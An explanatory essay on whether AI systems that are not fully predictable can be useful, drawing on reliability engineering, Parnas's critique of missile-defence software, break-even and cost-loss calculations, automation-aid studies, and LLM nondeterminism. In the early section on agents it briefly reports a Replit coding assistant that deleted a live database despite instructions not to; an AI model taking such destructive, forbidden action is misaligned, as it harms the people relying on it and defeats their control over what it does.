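# Can an AI system that is not fully predictable be useful? Reliability and usefulness in learned systems

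## What do "reliable", "predictable" and "useful" mean for a machine?

A reliable machine is one that people can depend on to do its job, and a predictable machine is one whose behaviour they can foresee. Both words are easy to apply to lifts and pocket calculators but harder to apply to artificial intelligence, because the programs that now answer questions, sort medical images and write code also make mistakes that their makers did not foresee. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a worldwide study by the AI company Anthropic, with more than 80,000 participants. The concern about AI that they raised most often was unreliability, which covered invented facts, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them. People still use these programs, and whether that makes sense depends partly on facts about the programs and partly on what "reliable",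 "predictable" and "useful" mean.

### Learned systems, language models and agents

A *learned system* is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. To build a spam filter this way, engineers collect messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its output mostly matches the labels. Because nobody writes down what makes a message spam, engineers cannot read the code to find out how the filter will classify a message unlike any in the collection.

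A *language model* is a learned system for text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Given some words, the model computes a probability for each fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The pick usually involves a random draw, so the same question can get different answers.

An *agent* is a learned system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as searching, running code or changing records. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) distinguish agents from predictive models, which turn an input into a label or a forecast, and from assistants, which offer advice but leave the decision to the user. An agent's mistakes can do harm directly because the agent itself acts, whereas a wrong label does harm only once somebody acts on it. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding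 assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

### Reliability over time and per use

Reliability is how dependably a system performs its intended function under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of uses. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as "continuity of correct service". The paper distinguishes reliability from availability, which is readiness for correct service, and from safety, which is the absence of catastrophic consequences. For example, a lift that locks itself at the ground floor whenever two of its sensors disagree may be very safe but very unreliable.

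Engineers express reliability as a probability. NIST's *Reliability or survival function*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the reliability function R(t) as the probability that a unit survives beyond time t. If F(t) is the probability that the unit has failed by then,

R(t) = 1 − F(t).

A pump with R(1,000 hours) = 0.95 has a 95% chance of getting through its first thousand hours without a failure.

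Measuring reliability over hours of operation suits a machine that runs continuously, such as a pump, better than one that mostly waits. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives an example of each. The software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was required to have a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, meaning it could be expected to fail on one of every thousand occasions when the reactor needed protection. Flight-control software runs throughout the flight, so its requirement is a rate, such as a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure per flight hour.

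Either figure can be used to calculate R under simple assumptions. If the failure rate is a constant λ per hour, then R(t) = e^(−λt). If each use fails with probability p, independently of earlier uses, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10⁻³ and ten uses, that is about 0.99. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that the per-use and per-hour measures are not interchangeable and that the statistical assumptions behind each require justification. For instance, if a language model has misread one message from a customer, it would be rash to assume that its chance of misreading that customer's next message is unchanged.

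A failure rate for a language model means little until someone has decided what counts as one use, which is not obvious. In the paper, a single prompt and its response count as one demand when the model does something narrow, like classifying a message, but a demand like "resolve one billing dispute" may take several turns. A model that errs in one reply out of fifty could fail in far more than one dispute out of fifty, or in fewer if later replies repair earlier ones.

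Even a deterministic program needs a probabilistic measure of reliability. Software does not wear out, and a program that failed on a certain input will in principle fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. Littlewood accepts this but points out that nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive. That depends on where and how the program is used, so a measure of reliability applies only to a program in a particular environment. An operating system that runs without trouble at one site can crash often at another. The users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which a reliability claim is made are its *operating envelope*.

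A system can follow its specification and still not perform its "intended function." Avižienis and colleagues count a failure when a service departs from its specification, and also when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A payroll program that deducts tax at last year's rate because its specification contains the old rate therefore fails every month, even though it follows the specification exactly.

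Pan and colleagues broaden the idea of function further for systems that generate text. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and they count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the question to a person. The second rule is easy to accept when a person is available to answer. The first is more debatable. Someone who wanted a phrase translated loses nothing if the translation is correct but the reasoning was invalid, whereas an agent that issues a correct refund on bad grounds was right by luck and may decide the next customer's case wrongly. Anyone who claims that a system is reliable has to say which of these events count as successes and which as failures.

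### Why accuracy on a test is a different quantity

Most headline scores for learned systems are average accuracies, meaning the share of a fixed set of tasks that the system got right. Pan and colleagues regard such a score as a measure of capability because it is not tied to a period of time, a number of uses or a range of operating conditions.

An average also doesn't show which tasks fail. Suppose two agents each score 80% on a hundred tasks. Agent A always succeeds at the same eighty and fails the other twenty, while agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task, each time it tries. Rabanser and colleagues observe that accuracy does not distinguish the two. Running every task twice would, because A would succeed both times on eighty tasks and B on about sixty-four. An office that uses A can learn which twenty jobs to keep for its staff, but if it uses B, somebody has to check all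 hundred because any of them could fail. The average also gives every failure the same weight, so a formatting slip lowers the score as much as a deleted file.

A test can also miss a failure because it covers only part of the system. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and carries out the wrong repair, though no single component seems to have failed. A test of the language model's answers would not have caught the error.

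Accuracy can still be used to estimate reliability if the test tasks are a fair sample of the demands the system will meet in service and the conditions match. One minus the accuracy is then an estimate of the probability of failure per demand. Littlewood likewise requires the test cases in all operational testing to be statistically representative of real use. That has to be shown for each system and each setting. Even then, the figure is an average over all demands, so researchers add separate measures of consistency (whether results repeat), robustness (whether they hold when the wording or surroundings change) and calibration (whether stated confidence matches actual success).

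### Four senses of "predictable"

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2020) notes that many people consider predictability vital in an AI system and asks what the word means. "Predictability" has at least four meanings in this debate, and a machine can be predictable in one sense but very unpredictable in another.

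In the simplest sense, a machine is predictable if the same input always produces the same output. A calculator meets this definition, but a language model that picks its words at random does not. This alone does not let an observer predict the output. A chess program that runs an identical search from an identical position will choose the same move each time, yet an opponent who has never seen the position cannot say in advance what that move will be.

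In a more demanding sense, a machine is predictable only if an observer can name each of its actions in advance. People often get by without this because they care about the outcome. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He also cannot guess Garry Kasparov's moves against a lesser grandmaster, but he expects Kasparov to win. His confidence in the driver depends on assuming that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads. One commenter under the essay finds nothing strange in this, and gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. The commenter can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and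 on how many people are in the room.

"Predictable", in a separate sense, means that we can predict the outcome, or at least how often it will occur. Sometimes we can predict only the frequency, as with a fair die, where about a sixth of many throws will be sixes but nobody can tell what the next throw will be.

In the remaining sense, a machine is predictable if someone can tell when it will fail. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary on trust in autonomous systems, separates predictability from reliability because a machine can fail predictably. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. A simple formula relates system A's performance to how winding the road is, and another relates system B's to fog. The results for systems E and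 F are so intricate that they may have no pattern. A passenger with a map can decide when to trust A, which makes it the better car to own even though its average is the same.

The "someone" may be a user, a second program built to forecast the system's failures, or the system itself. Rabanser and colleagues ask whether the system itself can recognise that it is likely to fail. They treat this as part of reliability, whereas the glossary separates predictability from reliability. Writers who seem to disagree about predictability sometimes just mean different things by the word.

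Feeling able to predict a system is different from being able to predict it. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a questionnaire to measure that feeling and gave it to 200 people who worked with a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. Explanations of the program's decisions changed how predictable people found it but not how well they predicted it. More randomness in the program made their predictions worse, but they did not find it any less predictable. The ratings were somewhat related to correct prediction, but a user's belief that a system is predictable is weak evidence that it is. In an earlier round of interviews, one participant said, "If it's too predictable then I wonder what the point of having it is," doubting whether predictability was even wanted.

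### Usefulness and the best alternative

A machine's *usefulness* is the expected benefit of using it, minus its costs and the harm of its failures, compared with the best alternative, which may be a person, an older program or nothing at all. Automatic captions with a mistake in every third sentence help a deaf viewer whose only other choice is a video without captions. Captions with the same error rate are of no use to a court that employs a stenographer. A system's *break-even reliability* is the success rate above which it beats the best alternative, and it can differ between two users of the same program.

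Usefulness also depends on where people choose to use a machine. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that a system that works for only some inputs may still have value, and that a self-driving car that is safe in clear weather can stay in the garage on foggy days. Some familiar devices rate very differently on reliability, predictability and usefulness.

| Machine | Does it do its job reliably? | What can an observer foretell? | Is it useful? |
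|---|---|---|---|
| A clock that is always five minutes slow | No, if the job is to show the right time | Every reading, including the error | Yes, to anyone who knows about the five minutes |
| A fair die | Yes, if the job is to give each face an equal chance | Only the frequencies | Yes, in a game, because no player can foresee a throw |
| A strong chess engine | Yes, if the job is to beat human players | The result, rarely the moves | Yes, for practice; a player who foresaw every move would learn nothing from it |
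| A daily forecast of the chance of rain | Yes, if rain follows on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast | How often rain will follow, not on which of those days | Yes, if it helps people more than the seasonal average does |
| A payroll program with last year's tax rate in its specification | No, though it repeats itself perfectly | Every payslip, for anyone who knows the rate | No, unless correcting the payslips costs less than making them another way |

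A clock that wanders up to ten minutes either way but is right on average is worse for catching a train than the first clock, because its owner cannot correct for an error of unknown size. Similarly, a forecaster who announced the seasonal average chance of rain every morning would get the frequency right but would never help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Some people argue that a learned system is useless if nobody can predict or rely on its behaviour. Others answer that, to be useful, a system need only be reliable enough for its task.

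## How reliable must a system be before it is worth using?

Every pump, clerk and railway fails sometimes, so nobody can sensibly argue that a machine is useless unless it is perfect. A careful critic of unreliable machines would argue like this instead:

1. A system that sometimes fails is worth using only if its users can avoid the failures, afford them or catch them in time.
2. The users cannot avoid the failures, because nobody can tell which uses will fail and so nobody can plan around them.
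3. The users cannot afford the failures, because the failures cost more than the successes earn.
4. The users cannot catch the failures, because finding them costs as much as doing the work without the system.
5. So the system is not worth using.

If a program that books train tickets gets the date wrong on one trip in ten, its owner should book by hand when one wrong ticket costs more than nine right ones save, the owner can't predict which trip will be wrong, and the only way to find the mistake is to check every booking as carefully as if making it.

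The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but the next three are claims about a particular job, so the argument can hold for a program in one job but not in another.

### Parnas's case against missile-defence software

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which newspapers called Star Wars. Its planners wanted a network of computers to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the programme on computing. Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that the panel had nine members and paid $1,000 a day. Parnas had worked for more than eight years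 on software for military aircraft and did not oppose military research.

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the eight essays that Parnas submitted with his resignation. He began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Continuous mathematics describes a traditional machine such as an amplifier, so a small change in input causes a small change in output. An engineer who keeps the parts within their normal range can rule out surprises. In software, changing one digit can send the program down a different path, and there are far too many paths to test them all.

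Parnas asked how so much software could be reliable enough to use, and answered that programming is "a trial and error craft". Programmers spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it. Companies release it when the rate of new errors has fallen to a level managers accept, and users learn to avoid the remaining bugs. Armed forces also relied on trial and error. Parnas described programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to change software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

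Nobody could test a missile defence system under realistic conditions before the war, and the war would end before anyone could repair a program. An attacker would choose the decoys and could disable sensors and communication links, so the designers could not know what the software would have to recognise or which parts of the network would still work. Parnas had seen programs cope well with broken parts, but only where past experience showed which failures were likely, the parts rarely failed and failed independently, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting damage. He thought missile defence met none of these conditions, and wrote that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded."

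His conclusion is about confidence in the software, not its failure rate. The software might have worked, but a government that cannot tell whether its missile shield will stop most missiles or none has to plan as if it had no shield.

Parnas expected no help from the artificial intelligence of his day. One common method was to collect rules of thumb from human experts and add a rule whenever the program met a case that the existing ones did not cover. He wrote of the resulting programs, "One never knows when the program will fail." People wrote those rules by hand, but his complaint applies at least as well to learned systems, whose rules nobody wrote.

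Other computer scientists disagreed with him. *Statement on SDI*, a draft from August 1985, quotes the journal *Science* on the controversy that the resignation had exposed in the field. Supporters of the programme replied that programmers had already tackled problems of comparable length and complexity. They accepted that testing the software might take as much innovation as the rest of the project, but thought that first-class people had an excellent chance of managing it. Neither reply quite answers the objection. Parnas's point was that the makers of earlier large systems had tested all of them extensively under realistic conditions, and the programme's supporters had yet to invent the new kind of test that this one needed. By December, Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* was also warning that reliable software for such a defence might be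 impossible.

A better reply is to lower the goal. If the government kept its nuclear deterrent and added a shield that might stop some missiles, a failure of the shield would leave the country roughly where it was before, apart from the money spent. Parnas's argument is much weaker against that plan because much less depends on the software. It is strongest against Reagan's stated goal, under which the country would rely on the shield instead of the deterrent.

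### The break-even success rate

Simple algebra shows how much depends on the cost of failure. Let *p* be the probability that a use succeeds. A success is worth *V*, an undetected failure costs *L*, and each use costs *c* to run. The best alternative is worth *A*, after allowing for its own costs and mistakes. On average, one use of the system is worth

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*.

Using the system pays when this exceeds *A*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives

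*p*(*V* + *L*) > *A* + *L* + *c*,

and so

*p* > (*A* + *L* + *c*) / (*V* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the failure rate that a user can tolerate:

1 − *p* < (*V* − *A* − *c*) / (*V* + *L*).

The numerator of this fraction is what the user gains over the alternative when the system works, and the denominator is the difference in value between a success and a failure. If *A* + *c* is at least as large as *V*, the numerator is zero or less, and even a perfect system is not worth using. For example, it is not worth paying for a language model to add up a column of figures when a spreadsheet does it correctly for free.

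The values in the table are invented, but they show how far apart the answers can be.

| Job | *V* | *L* | *A* | *c* | Break-even reliability | Failures a user can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing research ideas | 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 1 | about 0.6% | about 994 in 1,000 |
| Issuing refunds | 5 | 200 | 1 | 0.1 | about 98.1% | about 19 in 1,000 |
| Controlling a flight | 10⁴ | 10⁹ | 0 | 0 | about 99.999% | about 1 in 100,000 |

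**Research ideas.** Suppose a program proposes a hundred ideas and one is good. The good idea earns 1,000, ruling out the 99 bad ones costs 495, and running the program costs 100, so the laboratory gains 405. It can afford the failures because it can budget for the whole batch, even though nobody can tell in advance which idea will work. It does need enough money to cover batches that produce nothing, because at a 1% success rate a batch of a hundred has a 37% chance of containing no good idea. The program breaks even at a reliability of about 0.6% because bad ideas are cheap to rule out. If each one took an experiment costing 500, the break-even reliability would rise to about 33%.

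An agent that issues the right refund 95% of the time loses 5.35 per refund on average, whereas the staff would have earned 1. At 99% it earns 2.85, more than the staff. An unchecked agent that is right less than 98.1% of the time is therefore worse than using staff, as the critic claims. Wrong amounts are a realistic worry. When Rabanser and colleagues had agents handle simulated airline customers, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The weak premise here is that users cannot catch the failures. Comparing an amount with the order record probably takes less work than handling the whole request, and such a check would change the formula.

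**Flight control.** With these values, even a 99.99% success rate means an average loss of about 100,000 per flight to earn 10,000. Passengers cannot avoid a failure once they are in the air, and nobody has time to check each command to the control surfaces. The uselessness argument therefore holds for any flight controller that fails more than about once in 100,000 flights. For a controller that fails much less often, the false premise is again that the failures are too damaging to accept, because the successes now earn more than the rare failures lose.

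Even that threshold is too lenient for a new controller, because it is based on an alternative worth zero, as if the aircraft would otherwise stay on the ground, when airlines already have controllers that work. If flying with the existing one is worth 9,990, the tolerable failure rate drops from one in 100,000 flights to about one in 100 million. Littlewood gives an example of a similarly strict real requirement for flight-control software, one failure in a billion flight hours.

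The formula needs a value for *p*, and Parnas objected that nobody could have one for missile defence. Sometimes a trial can supply it. Suppose the office thinks its refund agent is equally likely to be 95% or 99.5% reliable. The average, 97.25%, is below break-even, so the office should not adopt the agent permanently on that evidence. But it can try the agent on 200 refunds, and should expect about ten mistakes if the lower figure is right and about one if the higher figure is. The office may lose money on the trial, but it can stop afterwards, whereas a country that tries out its missile shield in a nuclear war cannot.

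Averages also suit people who will repeat the gamble many times and can survive any single loss. If one bad failure would bankrupt a firm, it should demand more than the break-even rate. Rabanser and colleagues leave harmful rule-breaking out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

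### Why a more accurate forecast can be worth less

The formula counts every failure as equally bad, but a warning system can fail either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real event. Weather forecasters use the cost-loss model to calculate how much a forecast is worth to someone for whom one of these mistakes is worse than the other.

Suppose that a fruit grower can pay a cost *C* to heat an orchard for a night. If frost comes to an unheated orchard, the grower suffers a loss *D*. Heating costs *C* whatever happens, while leaving the heaters off costs *qD* on average, where *q* is the chance of frost. The grower should therefore heat the orchard whenever

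*q* > *C* / *D*.

If heating costs a grower 1 and prevents a frost loss of 20, the grower should heat whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. If heating costs 10, the threshold rises to 50%.

Now suppose frost comes on 10 nights in 100 and two forecasts are available. The rare-warning forecast gives 5 warnings, all correct, and misses the other 5 frosts, so it is right on 95 nights. The frequent-warning forecast gives 25 warnings, which cover all 10 frosts and include 15 false alarms, so it is right on 85 nights. The next table shows each grower's total cost from heating and lost fruit over the 100 nights.

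| Grower | Best fixed habit without a forecast | Following the rare-warning forecast (95% right) | Following the frequent-warning forecast (85% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating costs 1 | 100 (heat every night) | 105 | 25 |
| Heating costs 10 | 200 (never heat) | 150 | 250 |

The grower with cheap heating does far better with the less accurate forecast. The more accurate one is useless to that grower, because frost still comes on 5 of the 95 nights without a warning. At that rate, a little over 5%, the grower should run the heaters even when there is no warning. The grower with expensive heating needs the more accurate forecast, since frost follows only 40% of the other forecast's warnings, which makes it useless to that grower.

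Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, so a forecaster who never warned of frost would score 90%. That is higher than the frequent-warning forecast's score, but the forecaster would help neither grower. A forecast that gave the probability of frost each night could help both, because each grower could choose a different threshold for acting on it.

### What happens when people use imperfect aids

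The formula assumes that a system either does the job alone or is not used, but people often work with an aid. An alarm can be wrong fairly often and still help, because the person watching the same instruments can correct it. It can also do harm by distracting the person, even when it is usually right. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), by C. D. Wickens and S. R. Dixon, synthesizes earlier experiments to look for how reliable such aids must be before they start to help. Researchers in this field use "reliability" to mean the share of cases that an aid gets right, which is really its accuracy.

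Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe Wickens and Dixon's method in *Separation Management*, a study for the American aviation regulator. Wickens and Dixon chose experiments in which people could see all the raw data that the aid used and knew that the aid could be wrong. Each experiment also had to include a comparison without the aid and report how often the aid was right. By Rein and colleagues' count, sixteen studies qualified and gave 35 comparisons. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison as 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. They gave scores of 2 or −2 to a few results that went further in either direction, then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an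 aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

Later papers often repeat the number. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, for example, cites Wickens and Dixon for a critical range of 70–75%. But there is little evidence for any particular threshold.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis to find out whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. They removed studies without a proper comparison group, added three others, and measured the size of each effect as well as whether it was significant. That left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. More accurate aids still helped more, and the line now crossed zero benefit at 65% accuracy. However, the 95% confidence interval for that point ran from 39% to 72%, and the aids' accuracy accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much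 they helped.

All the negative results came from two of the twelve studies, which the same research group ran with very similar flying tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies there would be no crossover point to estimate, because the aids in the other ten helped or made no difference.

One of those two studies also shows why a single threshold can mislead. Its participants flew a simulated aircraft with aids that were right 60% of the time. When the aid caught every event but raised many false alarms, performance on a secondary task fell by more than two standard deviations. When it raised no false alarms but missed four events in five, performance fell by about one standard deviation on one measure and improved slightly on another. Like the two frost forecasts, the aids were right equally often but had very different effects. In another laboratory's visual search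 task, an aid that was right only 67% of the time helped people a great deal.

Even a single aid's score depends on what the analysts count. Rein and colleagues found that the conflict-prediction program scored well above their threshold if they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it rightly ignored, but below even the bottom of the interval if they gave no credit for those pairs. Most pairs of aircraft will never collide, so a controller learns little when the program correctly ignores them.

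An aid may also make people work harder without harming their results. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey had 65 engineering students do three tasks at once in a flight simulator. One task was to watch four engine gauges for faults. Some students had no alarm, and the others had an alarm that signalled between 68.75% and 93.75% of the faults and never raised a false alarm.

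Every group with an alarm caught more faults than the group without one. But students with the least reliable alarm spent as much time looking at the gauges as those with no alarm, and they lost their early lead in a tracking task they did at the same time. Onnasch and colleagues took this as partial support for a threshold around 70%. The groups were small and the students worked for only half an hour, so it's hard to know whether people could keep up the extra effort through a working day, or whether practice would make it unnecessary.

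People adjust to an aid's errors, though imperfectly. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier studies and found that people checked an aid's advice against other information more often when the aid performed worse. In one of his own experiments, participants gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to pay more attention to a tracking task. A score for detection accuracy would count that loss against the aid, even if the participants did better overall. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. Improving the aid therefore helps less than its own accuracy suggests.

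The way an aid presents its advice matters too. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants caught a smaller share of cases with a less reliable aid when its advice was moderately transparent. When the advice was highly transparent, the difference was not statistically significant. The 70% figure is therefore best treated as a rough average over particular alarms, tasks and displays, mostly in simulators. It does not come from research on language models, and it gives no reason to think that a chatbot becomes useful once it answers 70% of questions correctly.

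### Assisting a person and acting unattended

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Rabanser on the Princeton study of agents, write that a learned system for advertising, fraud detection or weather forecasting is useful as soon as it does better than existing methods (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog). Nobody expects such a system to be always right, and they add that people also tolerate a lot of error in medical diagnosis. But customers expect AI in a consumer product to work every time, they write, as they do with other software.

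The break-even formula explains most of this contrast. An advertiser cannot be sure who will buy a pair of shoes, so the alternative is another imperfect guess, and showing the advertisement to the wrong person costs almost nothing. Someone who asks a phone to set an alarm for six o'clock could have set it by hand in a few seconds, and may miss a flight if the phone gets it wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say that consumer software needs to work "deterministically", but customers surely want the right result each time, not merely the same one.

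Fraud detection shows that the reliability a system needs can vary within one industry, and even within one business, depending on the harm a failure would do. A bank that uses a learned system to choose which payments its staff should review can accept many false alarms. If it lets the same system, with the same accuracy, freeze accounts without human review, each false alarm may leave a customer unable to pay the rent.

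Rabanser and colleagues recommend, as a general rule, that an agent should be more reliable the more it does on its own. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system. They give the example of coding assistants, which became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect.

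In the refund example, a 90% agent acting alone loses 15.6 per refund on average. The same agent is worth 3.5 per refund if it only drafts refunds and a clerk spends 1 on reading each draft, catches every mistake and handles the rejected cases in the old way. The clerk working without the agent is worth 1 per refund. The improvement depends heavily on the clerk catching the mistakes, because if the clerk starts approving drafts without reading them, the agent is acting alone again.

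An assistant can be useful even if its user accepts none of its output unchanged. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who observes that colleagues, search engines and published papers are all wrong or incomplete in places. A colleague's half-right answer can still lead to a correct one when the two of them question it. Litt found an OpenAI model of early 2025 useful in the same way, though he rated it far below an expert colleague. This kind of use suits someone who can recognise a bad argument, and would suit a beginner much less.

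The claim about the 90% agent also depends on it failing unpredictably. If it failed only on requests that the office could recognise beforehand, such as those involving two currencies, staff could handle those and the agent could handle the rest unattended. With the same figures as before, that arrangement is worth 4.51 per refund. An agent that failed unpredictably would have to succeed on about 99.8% of refunds to be worth as much.

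## Must people be able to predict what a machine will do?

An agent whose failures nobody can foresee has to be far more reliable to be as useful as one whose failures people can predict. So it matters why learned systems are unpredictable and which kinds of prediction their users can do without.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

One source of unpredictability is that a language model picks its words partly at random, but engineers can easily remove this randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable word or word fragment, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same text.

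In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Horace He (2025), in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model a thousand times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

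The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. A server that runs a language model handles several users' prompts together, and the number of prompts in the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. How busy the server is can therefore slightly change the probabilities it computes for one person's prompt, and when two fragments are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks.

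Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that numbers are added in the same order whatever the batch size, and all thousand answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, then built on the method. Anyone willing to accept slower answers can therefore have a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

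Real users rarely send identical prompts. One customer writes "cancel my order" and another writes "I don't want the shoes any more", and a perfectly repeatable model may still handle them differently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Errica and colleagues on measuring how sensitive models are to prompt wording. Removing rounding differences does not reduce this sensitivity, because a reworded prompt is a new input.

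Training can also produce behaviour that nobody specified or expected, even in a system that always gives the same output for the same input. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical bank that uses a learned system to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The bank withholds the applicants' race from the system, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If the system is simple enough to inspect, an auditor might discover that it marks down people who come from very poor districts. If it is a complicated neural network, the type of program behind language models, the auditor may never find out why.

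Agents are even harder to predict because their early choices change what they encounter later. Suppose an agent looking for a hotel opens one of two equally promising search results. The page determines which prices it sees, and those determine which dates it suggests and whom it emails. Two runs of the same request can end with bookings in different towns. The answers about Feynman diverged in a similar way. They first split into only two groups, but each new fragment affected the ones after it, and by the end there were 80 versions. Hägele and colleagues point out that such variation usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and that an agent often cannot undo its actions.

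### Can a machine surprise its makers?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of Luigi Menabrea's article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In her notes to the translation, she wrote that the machine had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Readers have often taken this to mean that a machine does only what its programmer tells it to, which would imply that the programmer should always know what to expect.

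Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), considered the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had been hasty in working out what to expect. He thought the claim rested on a mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A person can know every rule in a program without knowing what it will print.

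Turing wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester University. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict how it would respond to a number they had not tried. Someone who had the program could in principle have worked out each reply, but someone who saw only the replies had little chance. The makers of a language model have every number in the program, but the calculation is so long that the only practical way to find out what the model will answer is to run it.

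Turing expected machines that learn to be harder to predict. He wrote that their teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside them, but might still predict their behaviour to some extent. Dog owners can likewise predict much of what their dogs will do without knowing how a dog's brain works. Turing also thought that a learned process could never be completely certain to give the right result, because if it were, the machine could not unlearn it.

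Turing had made a related remark in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*: "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." The remark concerns mistakes, which need not be surprising, since a clock that is always five minutes slow is wrong in a way its owner can predict.

Turing's 1950 paper gives a reason to expect mistakes from a machine that learns. It distinguishes errors of functioning, in which a fault makes the machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine works as designed but its output is false. A machine that draws general conclusions from past cases will sometimes draw a false one, even if every part works. This doesn't excuse any particular failure rate, because even a system that is wrong once in a million uses is fallible.

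In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people should abandon the belief that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. He described checkers programs that scored each possible move on factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. From time to time, a program reviewed its past games and changed how much weight it gave each factor. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

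The program's weights came from the games, though defenders of the belief could fairly say that a programmer had supplied the list of factors and the method for changing their weights. The opponent cannot foresee the program's tactics, whether or not we call the result original.

Wiener worried more about time than about originality. He accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did. But the machine could act much faster than they could think, so they might understand it only after the damage was done, as when a driver reacts too late to avoid a wall. A more practical standard than foreseeing every action is therefore that the people in charge can recognise that something is going wrong while they can still stop it.

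### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, is the usual example of a machine that was useful because its makers could not predict it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that chess has far too many positions for Deep Blue's programmers to have stored a good move for each. Even if they could have, the machine would have played no better than the people who chose the moves, who were not world champions. To build a stronger player than themselves, the programmers had to give up predicting its moves. They could still be confident that its moves would tend to lead to a win, because they had designed it to search for moves that did.

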